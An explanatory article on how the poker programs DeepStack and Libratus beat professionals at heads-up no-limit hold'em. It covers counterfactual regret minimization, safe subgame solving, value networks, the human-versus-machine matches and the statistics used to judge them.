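# How DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at heads-up no-limit poker

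## Heads-up no-limit hold'em and counterfactual regret minimization

DeepStack and Libratus are computer programs that beat professional players at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em (HUNL), the two-player form of poker in which a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. Researchers at the University of Alberta built DeepStack with partners at Charles University and the Czech Technical University in Prague, and tested it against 33 professionals in November and December 2016. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which beat four HUNL specialists in January 2017. Programs had already overtaken the best humans at backgammon, checkers, chess and Go, where both players see the whole position. Poker is an imperfect-information game because players cannot see their opponents' cards. Both programs use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a method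 that dates from 2007, to approximate an equilibrium strategy.

### The game and its unit of score

A hand begins with two forced bets. The player designated as dealer puts in the small blind, and the opponent puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards (the flop) are then dealt face up, followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with another round of betting after each deal. On their turn, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any whole number of chips at least as large as the last bet. If nobody folds, the player who can make the best five-card hand from their two private cards and the five public cards wins the pot. DeepStack and Libratus both played with stacks of 200 big blinds (20,000 chips, with a big blind of 100). After every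 hand, the players swapped positions and their stacks were reset to that size, which made each hand a fresh sample of the same game.

Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/g. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, note that professionals regard 50 mbb/g as a sizable margin. They also note that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g on average, 1,000 mbb in the big blind and 500 in the small blind. Poker players usually count big blinds per 100 hands, and one big blind per 100 hands equals 10 mbb/g.

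### Why a player has to act at random

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the river, and a player bets another 100 with cards that are either certain to win or certain to lose. The opponent risks 100 to win 200 by calling, so calling breaks even if exactly one such bet in three is a bluff. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent can safely fold every time and the strong cards earn nothing extra, while more frequent bluffing lets the opponent profit by always calling. A bluff risks 100 to win 100, so the opponent has to call half the time to make bluffing unprofitable. Both players need to randomize these choices because the other could exploit any pattern.

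Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action in poker depends on the probability of playing it, whereas a strong chess move stays strong however often a player makes it. The value also depends on what the player would have done with other cards, because that determines what a bet reveals. A poker program therefore cannot search as chess programs do, by working out the best play in one situation without regard to the rest of the game.

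### Equilibrium and exploitability

A strategy assigns a probability to every action at every decision point. Write u(σ₁, σ₂) for player 1's average winnings when player 1 uses strategy σ₁ and player 2 uses σ₂. The game is zero-sum, so player 2 wins −u(σ₁, σ₂). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies (σ₁\*, σ₂\*) from which neither player gains by changing only their own:

u(σ₁, σ₂\*) ≤ u(σ₁\*, σ₂\*) ≤ u(σ₁\*, σ₂), for every σ₁ and σ₂.

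The middle quantity, v, is the value of the game to player 1. The right-hand inequality means that player 1 wins at least v on average with σ₁\*, whatever the opponent does, and the left-hand one means that player 2 loses at most v on average with σ₂\*. A player who alternates between the two positions and plays the equilibrium strategy in each therefore averages at least v in one and at least −v in the other, so at least zero over a pair of hands. The alternation matters because the positions are unequal. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts the dealer's advantage in limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes, between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g.

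The exploitability of a strategy is how much more it loses to its worst-case opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. This strategy only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, though anyone who noticed the habit could beat that opponent every round. Moravčík and colleagues use this example to argue that two poker programs can draw a match and still differ enormously in exploitability.

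### Regret matching in rock-paper-scissors

CFR builds on regret matching, a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain it with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. A player shows rock, the opponent shows paper, and the player's payoff is −1. Against paper, showing paper would have brought 0 and scissors +1. The regret for an action is the payoff it would have brought minus the payoff the player actually got:

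- rock: −1 − (−1) = 0
- paper: 0 − (−1) = 1
- scissors: 1 − (−1) = 2

Regret matching plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. The regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the next strategy plays them with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose the player then plays scissors against rock. The new regrets, in the same order, are 1, 2 and 0, which bring the running totals to 1, 3 and 2. The strategy for the third round is therefore 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

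Always choosing the action with the largest regret would make a player predictable. Regret matching only partly solves this, since an opponent who did the same calculations would see the lean towards scissors and play rock. The rule is useful in self-play before any real match. Two simulated players both apply it round after round, and the program averages all the strategies they used. Although the strategy varies widely from round to round, the average approaches a third for each sign.

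### From one decision to many

Poker has far too many complete plans for a hand to run regret matching in practice with each plan as a single action. Even Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10^86 deterministic plans. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. It keeps a separate set of regrets at each decision point instead. They proved that the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at all these points, so minimizing each one separately is enough to minimize the regret for the whole game. Li and Huang (2026), in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, still describe CFR as the dominant family of algorithms for large imperfect-information games.

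A decision point I consists of everything the acting player can see: their private cards, the public cards and the betting so far. The algorithm starts with every action equally likely at every point and then repeats three steps. (The raised t and T below number the iterations; they are not powers.)

1. Compute the counterfactual value of each action a at each decision point I:

   v(I, a) = Σₕ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a)

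The sum runs over the states h that the player cannot tell apart at I, one for each pair of cards the opponent might hold. π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to h, and u(h, a) is the player's average winnings after taking action a at h if both players then follow their current strategies.

2. Add to the running regret for each action the difference between its value and the value of the current mixture, v(I):

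   Rᵀ(I, a) = Σₜ [vᵗ(I, a) − vᵗ(I)], for t = 1 to T

3. Set the next strategy by regret matching:

   σᵀ⁺¹(I, a) = R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b)

R⁺ is the running regret when positive and zero otherwise, and the sum is over all actions b at that point. If no regret is positive, every action gets the same probability.

The word "counterfactual" refers to π₋ᵢ(h), which leaves out the player's own earlier choices. The calculation assumes that the player played to reach I, even if the current strategy would seldom do so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that weighting by the opponent's choices alone keeps the updates from vanishing at points the player rarely visits.

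Kuhn poker is small enough to work through an update by hand. The deck has three cards, numbered 1 to 3, each player antes one chip, and the only bet allowed is one more chip. Suppose player 2 holds the 2 and faces a bet. In the first iteration player 1 bets half the time with any card, so the states in which player 1 holds the 1 and the 3 each have probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Calling wins two chips in one state and loses two in the other, so its counterfactual value is 0. Folding loses one chip in both, so its value is −1/6. Player 2's current half-and-half mixture is worth −1/12, which gives calling a regret of +1/12 and folding a regret of −1/12, and in the next iteration player 2 always calls. Bluffing with the 1 then loses chips, so player 1's regret for bluffing falls. As player 1 bluffs less, calling becomes less profitable. Player 2's average strategy with the 2 approaches the equilibrium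 frequency of one call in three.

The average strategy weights each iteration's strategy at a decision point by the probability that the player's own choices reach that point. With these weights, any fixed strategy has the same expected winnings against the opponent's average strategy as it would have had, on average, against the opponent's sequence of strategies. So if player 1's average regret is at most ε, no single strategy could beat player 1's actual average winnings by more than ε against player 2's average strategy. The same holds for player 2. One player's winnings are the other's losses, so the actual winnings cancel when the two bounds are added. The average strategies are therefore an approximate equilibrium, in which the players' possible gains from switching strategies total at most 2ε.

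Zinkevich and colleagues also bounded how fast ε shrinks. After T iterations a player's average regret is at most

Δ · |I| · √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, |I| is the number of the player's decision points and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. The 1/√T means a hundred times as many iterations for a tenfold gain in accuracy. Actual runs did better than that. On a simplified limit hold'em with 10^12 states, the strategy was exploitable by just under 13 thousandths of a bet per hand after 200 million iterations and by 2.2 after two billion, a nearly sixfold improvement where the bound promises about threefold. Both figures refer to the simplified game, and say nothing about how the strategy would fare against an opponent playing the real one.

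### Limit hold'em, where the method went all the way

Limit hold'em has about 3.2 × 10^14 decision points. Polaris, a program from the Alberta group, narrowly lost a limit match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. The 2008 version was still far from perfect. Bowling and colleagues later calculated that a worst-case opponent could win 235 mbb/g from it, although it lost only 22 mbb/g in a long match against a nearly perfect program.

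That program was Cepheus, which the same group announced in 2015. Merging interchangeable suits cuts limit hold'em to 1.4 × 10^13 decision points without losing strategic information, and Cepheus covers all of them. The group used CFR+, a variant that resets negative running regrets to zero, so that an action that has done badly is tried again as soon as it does well. The computation took 1,579 iterations and 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The resulting strategy is exploitable by 0.986 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because someone who played the best possible counter-strategy for 70 years, 12 hours a day at 200 hands an hour, could not show with 95 percent confidence that Cepheus plays imperfectly.

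### Why CFR alone could not handle no-limit

The same brute-force approach was hopeless for HUNL. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) counted 6.4 × 10^161 decision points, or 2.8 × 10^160 after merging equivalent suits. Standard CFR stores two numbers for every action at every decision point, which takes 523 terabytes for limit hold'em and about 10^138 yottabytes for HUNL (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

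Moravčík and colleagues compare the figure of 10^160 with the roughly 10^170 positions in Go. The comparison somewhat overstates poker's complexity, because the count depends heavily on chip size. With blinds of 1 and 2 and stacks of 400, a player still has 200 big blinds, but Johanson finds only 1.4 × 10^48 decision points. Using smaller chips multiplies that count by more than 10^113 but adds choices, such as betting 101 chips instead of 100, that hardly affect strategy. Even 1.4 × 10^48 is more than 10^33 times the count for limit hold'em.

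Programs therefore solved an abstraction, a smaller game that merges similar cards or allows only a few bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm give the example of a king-high flush and a queen-high flush, which an abstraction might treat as identical. A common betting abstraction allowed only a fold, a call, a pot-sized bet and a bet of all one's chips. The abstract game had on the order of 10^14 situations, which CFR could handle. During play, the program translated the real situation into the abstract game, looked up the answer and translated it back. Johanson (2016) calls this procedure "Abstraction-Solving-Translation".

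Translation was a weak spot because a human opponent can bet amounts that the abstraction lacks. Programs usually rounded these bets to the nearest allowed size. Rounding 101 chips to 100 is harmless, but with so few sizes available, most of the rounding was much coarser. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, describe a program that treats bets of half the pot and of one and a half times the pot as pot-sized bets. An opponent who knows only this about the program's strategy can bet the larger amount with strong cards and the smaller one with weak cards, and the program will respond to both in the same way. Schnizlein and colleagues could work out a program's rounding rule with high accuracy within 100 hands. They proposed rounding at random, with probabilities that depend on how close the real bet is to each allowed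 size, and this made the strategies less exploitable. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, later objected that the existing translation rules were heuristics without theoretical justification.

Solving a finer abstraction on a bigger computer was not guaranteed to help either. Waugh and colleagues found in 2009 that the equilibrium of a finer abstraction can be more exploitable in the real game than that of a coarser one. The abstraction-based program Claudico lost to professionals in 2015, and later tests showed that other programs of this kind were easy to exploit. DeepStack and Libratus kept CFR but also ran it during each hand on the current situation.

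## How DeepStack and Libratus solve the rest of a hand during play

During a hand, both programs work on a subgame, which is the rest of the hand from the current public situation, including every combination of private cards the players could hold. A subgame is far smaller than the whole game, so a program can solve it in much finer detail. But the right strategy in a subgame depends on what the players could have done outside it.

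### The coin game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a two-player coin game. Only player 1 sees how a fair coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, for a payoff of 0.5 if it landed heads and −0.5 if it landed tails, or let player 2 guess how it landed. If player 2 guesses, player 1 loses 1 for a right guess and wins 1 for a wrong one.

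Suppose player 2 guesses heads with probability q. Player 1 then averages 1 − 2q by letting player 2 guess when the coin shows heads, and 2q − 1 when it shows tails. If player 2 guesses at random (q = 1/2), both values are zero, so player 1 can average 0.25 by selling on heads for 0.5 and letting player 2 guess on tails for 0. At q = 1/4, the two values are 0.5 and −0.5, the same as the sale prices, so player 1 averages zero whether or not they sell. Player 2 cannot do better, because player 1 can always average zero by selling every time.

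Swapping the sale prices, so that tails brings 0.5 and heads −0.5, changes the right q to 3/4. The guessing subgame is still the same, so a program that examined only that subgame could not determine which q was correct. In poker, selling corresponds to everything the opponent could have done earlier in the hand instead of reaching the current situation.

### Offering the opponent a way out

Playing the best strategy against the opponent's estimated range, meaning the probability of each possible holding given the opponent's actions, relies on an assumption about how the opponent plays, and an opponent who plays differently can exploit it. Suppose a rough strategy for the whole coin game, which Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint, has player 1 let player 2 guess three-quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. When player 2 gets to guess, the coin then shows heads three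 times in five, so the best reply is to guess heads every time. But player 1 can depart from the blueprint by selling on heads and letting player 2 guess on tails, which earns player 1 an average of 0.75.

Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving. In their example, it does worse than leaving the blueprint alone. Player 2's blueprint is to guess heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeit 1, which limits player 1 to an average of at most 0.5. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) also warns that exploitability can rise significantly when a program re-solves a subgame from the ranges alone.

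DeepStack and Libratus both rely on a remedy that Burch, Johanson and Bowling published in 2014. The program solves an augmented subgame in which the opponent first chooses, for each possible holding, whether to play on or take a fixed payoff. In the original version, this payoff is what the opponent could get with that holding against the program's old strategy. If a new strategy lets the opponent get more than the fixed payoff with some holding, the simulated opponent plays on with it, and the solver has to adjust. The program could keep the opponent to the fixed payoffs by sticking to its old strategy, so an exact solution never leaves it more exploitable than before.

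In the coin game, player 1's expected payoff from letting player 2 guess under the blueprint is 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. Let q be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. If player 2 stops forfeiting, keeping player 1 from getting more than those payoffs requires 1 − 2q ≤ 0 and 2q − 1 ≤ 0.5, so q must lie between 1/2 and 3/4. That rules out guessing heads every time, but also the best answer, 1/4. If the limits are instead 0.5 and −0.5, which player 1 would get against the best strategy, only q = 1/4 satisfies both inequalities. Player 2 can therefore recover the best strategy from the opponent's values alone. DeepStack and Libratus both use estimates of such values, and give up the strict guarantee of never doing worse than the old strategy.

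### DeepStack: solving afresh at every decision

DeepStack never holds a strategy for the whole game. Each time it has to act, it solves an augmented subgame from the current public situation, picks an action at random with the computed probabilities, and discards the strategy. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. Between decisions the program keeps only two lists, its own range and the opponent's counterfactual value for each holding. It updates them as follows:

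- After its own action, DeepStack replaces the opponent's values with the ones it has just computed for that action. It also updates its own range by Bayes' rule. If the strategy always bets with one holding and bets a quarter of the time with another, a bet makes the first holding four times as likely relative to the second.
- After a card is dealt, it takes the opponent's values for that card from the last solution, and removes holdings that contain the card from its own range.
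- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

The last rule works even though an opponent's bet usually reveals something about their hand, because the stored values already assume the opponent's best action with each holding. Any other action can do no better, so the values remain valid upper limits. The next solution starts from the actual pot, whatever the opponent bet, so DeepStack doesn't need to round bets to sizes in an abstraction.

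DeepStack also needs no estimate of the opponent's range in principle, because the extra decision in the augmented subgame determines which hands the opponent would continue with. It still used an estimate to speed up the first solution of each betting round. When DeepStack was first to act in the round, it made the simulated opponent continue with cards from the estimated range 90 percent of the time. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is wrong.

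### The depth limit and the value networks

Solving to the end of the hand is feasible only on the turn and the river. Before the flop and on the flop, DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows.

Chess programs also stop at a depth limit, where an evaluation function gives each position a number. A public situation in poker has no fixed value, because the value of a pair of kings depends on how often the opponent would have bet this way with worse cards. DeepStack's networks therefore take both players' ranges as input, along with the pot size and the public cards, and return a counterfactual value for every hand each player could hold. Each iteration of CFR changes the strategies and therefore the ranges at the depth limit, so the program has to run the network again each time.

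The two main networks each have seven hidden layers of 500 units. They group holdings into 1,000 clusters to keep the input manageable. A final step adjusts the outputs so that one player's expected winnings equal the other's losses.

Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks from the end of the game backwards. They generated 10 million turn situations with random cards, pots and ranges, solved each one with CFR+, and trained the turn network on the solutions. They then solved 1 million flop situations with DeepStack's depth-limited method, using the turn network for everything beyond the flop, and trained the flop network on those solutions. A third network, for the end of the first betting round, saved the program from evaluating all 22,100 possible flops in its early iterations. None of the training used records of human play. On situations held back from training, the average Huber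 loss, a measure of error, was 0.026 of the pot for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network. The flop network's error on its training data was only 0.008, which suggests that a million examples were rather few.

### What DeepStack's theorem covers

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the value estimates are off by less than ε, and each solution takes T iterations of CFR, the exploitability of the resulting strategy is less than

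k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. A more detailed version in their supplement shows the effect of repeated solving. After d re-solving steps the bound is (d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε, with constants k and j, so errors add up over a hand but do not multiply.

The theorem does not apply to the version of DeepStack that played. To act at human speed, the program considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, and Moravčík and colleagues say that this restriction voids the guarantee. The depth limit alone would have left up to 10^17 decision points to solve, and restricting the bet sizes cut this to about 10^7. The loss of accuracy seems to have been modest. In 100 random river situations, a tree with only pot-sized and all-in bets gave counterfactual values whose absolute errors summed to 25.5 mbb/g on average. Using nine bet sizes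 reduced this to 18.1 but made the tree nine times as large. The choice of bet size mattered more than the number of sizes, since replacing the pot-sized bet with one of twice the pot raised the error to 64.8.

DeepStack also departed from the proof by using the opponent's values from self-play instead of those for a best response to DeepStack's strategy. The self-play values gave less exploitable strategies in preliminary tests on smaller games, but Moravčík and colleagues had no theoretical justification for them. The theorem was the first to show that depth-limited search can be sound in poker, but it gives no figure for DeepStack's own exploitability.

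### Libratus: the blueprint

Libratus starts from a precomputed strategy for an abstraction of the whole game. The abstraction keeps every holding separate in the first two betting rounds. On the turn it merges 55 million combinations of private and public cards into 2.5 million buckets, and on the river it merges 2.4 billion into 1.25 million. It also allows only certain bet sizes, though it includes many in the early rounds. In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm put the resulting game at 10^12 decision points.

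Libratus computed its strategy with Monte Carlo CFR, which samples the game instead of going through all of it at every iteration. In each simulated hand, the algorithm tries every action for one player but only one randomly chosen action at each of the other player's decisions. It then updates the first player's regrets, and the players switch roles. In the second half of the run, Libratus usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times as fast. It still tried them occasionally in case they became worthwhile as the strategies changed.

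Libratus follows the blueprint only in the first two betting rounds, where it rounds an unfamiliar bet to a nearby size. From the turn on, it uses the blueprint mainly to estimate how much each possible hand is worth to the opponent. These estimates can be good even when the strategy is poor. In a two-round version of hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02 percent the size of the full game. A worst-case opponent could beat the resulting strategy for player 1 by 112 mbb/g. Yet the abstraction gave an estimate of 35 mbb/g for player 2's winnings under perfect play, close to the true figure of about 37.

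### Nested subgame solving

When play reaches the turn, Libratus solves the rest of the hand without grouping different hands together. Each time the opponent bets, it solves a new subgame that includes the exact bet, using the previous solution as the blueprint. For each hand the opponent could have, the fixed payoff is the value of the best action the opponent could have chosen in the existing abstraction. This is meant to keep the opponent from gaining anything by choosing an unexpected bet size. Libratus also changed its own bet sizes by up to 8 percent from hand to hand, so that opponents had to keep adjusting.

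Brown and Sandholm also changed the fixed payoffs to account for the opponent's earlier mistakes. Earlier methods defended equally against every holding, including a two and a seven of different suits, which a player should fold at the start. An opponent who reaches the turn with those cards has already made a costly mistake. Libratus adds the cost of such mistakes to the fixed payoff, so it can concentrate on holdings the opponent is more likely to have. In the coin game, player 1 gives up 0.5 under the blueprint by not selling on heads. Raising the fixed payoff for heads from 0 to 0.5 widens the permitted range of q to 1/4 through 3/4, which now includes the best answer.

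Their theorem compares Libratus's kind of solution with an ideal strategy, the least exploitable one possible when the blueprint is changed only inside the subgames. If the estimate of what the opponent can win against the ideal strategy is off by at most Δ for every holding in every subgame, solving each subgame as it comes up gives a strategy at most 2Δ more exploitable than the ideal. The theorem covers a variant that maximizes the smallest improvement over all the opponent's holdings, and restricting the choice of bets inside the subgame can break that condition. The theorem also doesn't limit the harm from mistakes in the first two rounds, because the ideal strategy contains them too.

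When a hand reached the turn with betting still possible, Libratus used unsafe solving for its first solution there and safe solving for its responses to later bets. A safe first solution would have required stored values for every holding on the turn, which would have made the blueprint about 50 times as large.

### The overnight self-improver

Rounding bets in the first two rounds left a weakness that observant opponents could look for. Each night during the match, Libratus picked about three first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used and computed proper responses to them. To choose two of these, it scored the gaps between neighbouring sizes in the abstraction. Each bet added its distance from the nearer end of its gap to that gap's score, so the highest scores went to gaps where opponents bet often and rounding was coarse. Libratus then added a size inside each of the two top-scoring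 gaps. Between half the pot and the whole pot, for example, the added size would be 0.71 of the pot.

The third size was the most common one of the day. Libratus used its response to that size only against a player who had bet the same size eight times in a row in the same situation. This response mattered little in the match because the professionals changed their bet sizes almost daily. The other additions mattered more, and by the end about half of all hands involved a strategy from the self-improver. The self-improver used the professionals' bets to choose which gaps to fill, but it did not look for their mistakes, and its responses were meant to hold up against any opponent.

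### Tests on small games

Nobody can compute exact exploitability for full HUNL, so Brown and Sandholm tested their methods on versions with two or three betting rounds. In the first experiment, a program followed a blueprint until the last betting round and then solved the rest of the hand once. Both players had the same two bet sizes, so the experiment tested only the effect of merging cards. The figures are exploitabilities in mbb/g.

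| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by a factor of four or more in every game. Unsafe solving did best in the small game and made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in the large one. The failure was hard to foresee. With coarser blueprints for the same large game, of 200 or 2,000 buckets, unsafe solving had cut exploitability by about three-quarters, and it failed only with the finest blueprint, of 30,000. (The 2017 paper gives figures ten times smaller for the small game, with the same ratios between methods.)

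Much of safe solving's success comes from the estimated payoffs. In the three-round game, the original 2014 method, which has a strict guarantee, reduced exploitability only from 346 to 252.

The second experiment tested responses to an unfamiliar bet. One player could bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot, and the other player's abstraction lacked the three-quarters size. With the best available rounding rule, the second player's strategy was exploitable by 1,465 mbb/g. Nested unsafe solving reduced this to 148 and nested safe solving to 119. Leaving out one bet size did far more damage than merging cards had in the first experiment, which supports designing both programs to compute a response to the actual bet where they could.

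### The two designs compared

DeepStack and Libratus differ mainly in the first two betting rounds. Libratus's subgames always ran to the end of the hand, and *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that solving them early on therefore took too much computation. DeepStack avoided this problem by using value networks, which introduced estimation errors. Both approaches have to consider every private hand that fits the public situation. This is manageable in hold'em, where each player has at most 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis that includes DeepStack, points out that the number is intractably large in some games.

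| | DeepStack | Libratus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepared in advance | Value networks | Blueprint for the whole game |
| First two rounds | Solves to the end of the round, then uses a network | Follows the blueprint and rounds unfamiliar bets |
| Turn and river | Solves to the end of the hand | Solves to the end of the hand |
| Changes during the match | None | About three new bet sizes a night |
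| Computing beforehand | Over 175 core-years and half a GPU-year for training data | About 3 million core-hours (340 core-years) for blueprints |
| Computing during play | One GTX 1080 graphics card | 50 supercomputer nodes per game |
| Average time per hand | 7 seconds | 13 seconds |

DeepStack and Libratus differed much more in the computing they used during play than before it. Libratus played up to eight games at once on 400 nodes, using about 1.5 million core-hours for nested solving and another 1.5 million or so for the self-improver. The total, including exploratory experiments, was about 12 million core-hours. Brown and Sandholm's conference summary gives 25 million, apparently because it includes the half of each node's cores that Libratus left idle.

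## The matches against professionals and the strength of the evidence

A weaker poker player can easily finish ahead after thousands of hands, because luck in a few large pots can outweigh a steady difference in skill. To show that a program plays better than professionals, researchers have to reduce the effect of luck or have them play enough hands to average it out.

### Claudico and the disputed tie

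Claudico, which Brown, Sandholm and Sam Ganzfried built at Carnegie Mellon, was the first program to play a no-limit match against leading professionals. It played 20,000 hands against each of four HUNL specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, at a Pittsburgh casino in April and May 2015. To reduce the effect of luck, the organizers paired the players and mirrored the deals, so Claudico played each player's cards against that player's partner. The humans won by 732,713 chips over the 80,000 hands, or 91.6 mbb/g with a big blind of 100 chips.

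Carnegie Mellon's press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a "statistical tie". Sandholm argued that the professionals' lead was less than half a percent of the 170 million chips bet, according to *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015). But that ratio is little help in judging whether the lead was due to luck, which depends on how widely results vary from hand to hand. Polk replied on Twitter that he "wouldn't say that's a tie". In the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), he doubted that the scientists would have called it one if Claudico had been ahead.

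Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, reports that the humans' win, which he calls relatively decisive, was significant at the 90 percent level but not at the 95 percent level. He describes hands in which Claudico made serious mistakes because it rounded bets. In one, it folded an ace and a four after putting in nearly half of its 20,000 chips, although a call needed only about a 25 percent chance of winning to be profitable. It had rounded down the opponent's raise and looked up a strategy for a much smaller pot. Polk thought Claudico was strongest on the river, the only round in which it computed its strategy during play.

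### DeepStack against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit DeepStack's opponents, and the Alberta group accepted only people who described themselves as professional poker players. Thirty-three players from 17 countries took part between November 7 and December 12, 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands online, at up to four tables at once. The top three finishers received 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 completed their 3,000 hands, one of them after the deadline. The other 22 played 11,852 hands between them.

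DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g (95 percent confidence interval) over all 44,852 hands, which is more than four standard errors above zero. The individual results were much noisier. Of the 11 players who finished, three won chips from DeepStack and only four lost by a statistically significant margin. Moravčík and colleagues therefore relied mainly on AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from the results. With AIVAT, DeepStack's overall win rate was 486 ± 40 mbb/g, and ten of the 11 players lost by a statistically significant margin.

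| Finisher | DeepStack's win rate in chips (mbb/g) | With AIVAT (mbb/g) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Martin Sturc | −515 ± 575 | 70 ± 119 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −65 ± 648 | 126 ± 103 |
| Prakshat Shrimankar | 174 ± 667 | 139 ± 97 |
| Ivan Shabalin | 153 ± 633 | 170 ± 99 |
| Lucas Schaumann | 160 ± 576 | 207 ± 87 |
| Phil Laak | 774 ± 677 | 212 ± 143 |
| Kaishi Sun | 5 ± 729 | 363 ± 116 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −87 ± 753 | 411 ± 138 |
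| Antonio Parlavecchio | 1,096 ± 962 | 618 ± 212 |
| Pol Dmit (finished late) | 883 ± 793 | 1,008 ± 156 |
| Muskan Sethi | 2,144 ± 1,019 | 1,009 ± 184 |

### How AIVAT removes luck

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, start from the result of a hand and add a correction for each random event whose probabilities they know. If outcome o occurred, the correction is

Σₐ p(a) · u(a) − u(o),

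where p(a) is the probability of outcome a and u(a) is an estimate of what the player can expect to win after it. The correction is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck. It averages zero whatever the estimates are, because each outcome occurs with its known probability.

Poor estimates leave more noise in the corrected scores but don't favour either player. Suppose both players are all-in and, depending on the last card, DeepStack wins 300 chips a quarter of the time and loses 100 otherwise, which averages zero. With correct estimates, the correction is −300 after a good card and +100 after a bad one, so the corrected score is always zero. If the estimate for a good card is 200 instead, the expected value before the card appears to be −25. The corrections are then −225 and +75, which give scores of 75 a quarter of the time and −25 otherwise, and the average is still zero.

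AIVAT treats the program's bets, calls and folds in the same way, since DeepStack's programmers know the probabilities it used. It also averages the result over every pair of private cards DeepStack could have held, weighting each pair by how likely DeepStack was to play it that way. This works because the opponent couldn't see DeepStack's cards and would have acted the same way against any of them. The opponent's random choices still add noise.

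In tests with value estimates from a very small abstraction of HUNL, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by 68 percent. DeepStack's value estimates were much better, and the reduction in its matches was 85 percent. The standard error of a win rate is the standard deviation per hand divided by the square root of the number of hands, so an 85 percent reduction cuts the number of hands needed for the same precision by a factor of about 44 (1/0.15²). A match of 3,000 hands is then as informative as one of about 133,000 hands scored in chips. The overall intervals shrank slightly less, from 220 to 40, which is equivalent to playing about 30 times as many hands.

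The AIVAT figure is reliable only if the value estimates were chosen before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted the estimates to the results of 10,000 published hands from a later poker match. They could then "prove" that every player had won, and also that every player had lost. DeepStack's networks were already trained when its matches began, so this problem does not seem to affect its result. Its win rate in chips is also almost the same as the AIVAT figure.

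### Libratus against four specialists

Libratus played at the same Pittsburgh casino from January 11 to 30, 2017. Its opponents were Les and Kim, who had both played Claudico, and two other HUNL specialists, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. The organizers lengthened the match to 120,000 hands to improve the chance of a significant result, according to Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*. They again used mirrored cards, and one player in each pair sat in a separate room. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000 from a prize pool of $200,000, and they split the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of the four.

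Libratus beat the four professionals by a total of 1,766,250 chips, an average of 14.7 chips a hand. With a big blind of 100 chips, that is 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (147 mbb/g). Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 for this result, treating the hands as independent. Libratus also beat each of the four individually.

Libratus's two-sided p-value of 0.0002 puts its win about 3.7 standard errors from zero, which implies a standard error of about 147 / 3.7 ≈ 40 mbb/g. If results varied as much from hand to hand in Claudico's match, the standard error over its 80,000 hands would have been roughly 40 × √(120,000 / 80,000) ≈ 49 mbb/g. The humans' win of 91.6 mbb/g would then be about 1.9 standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 90 percent level (1.64) but not at the 95 percent level (1.96), as Ganzfried reported. The 95 percent interval runs from a loss of about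 4 mbb/g for the humans to a win of about 188, so the evidence favoured the humans but did not rule out a tie.

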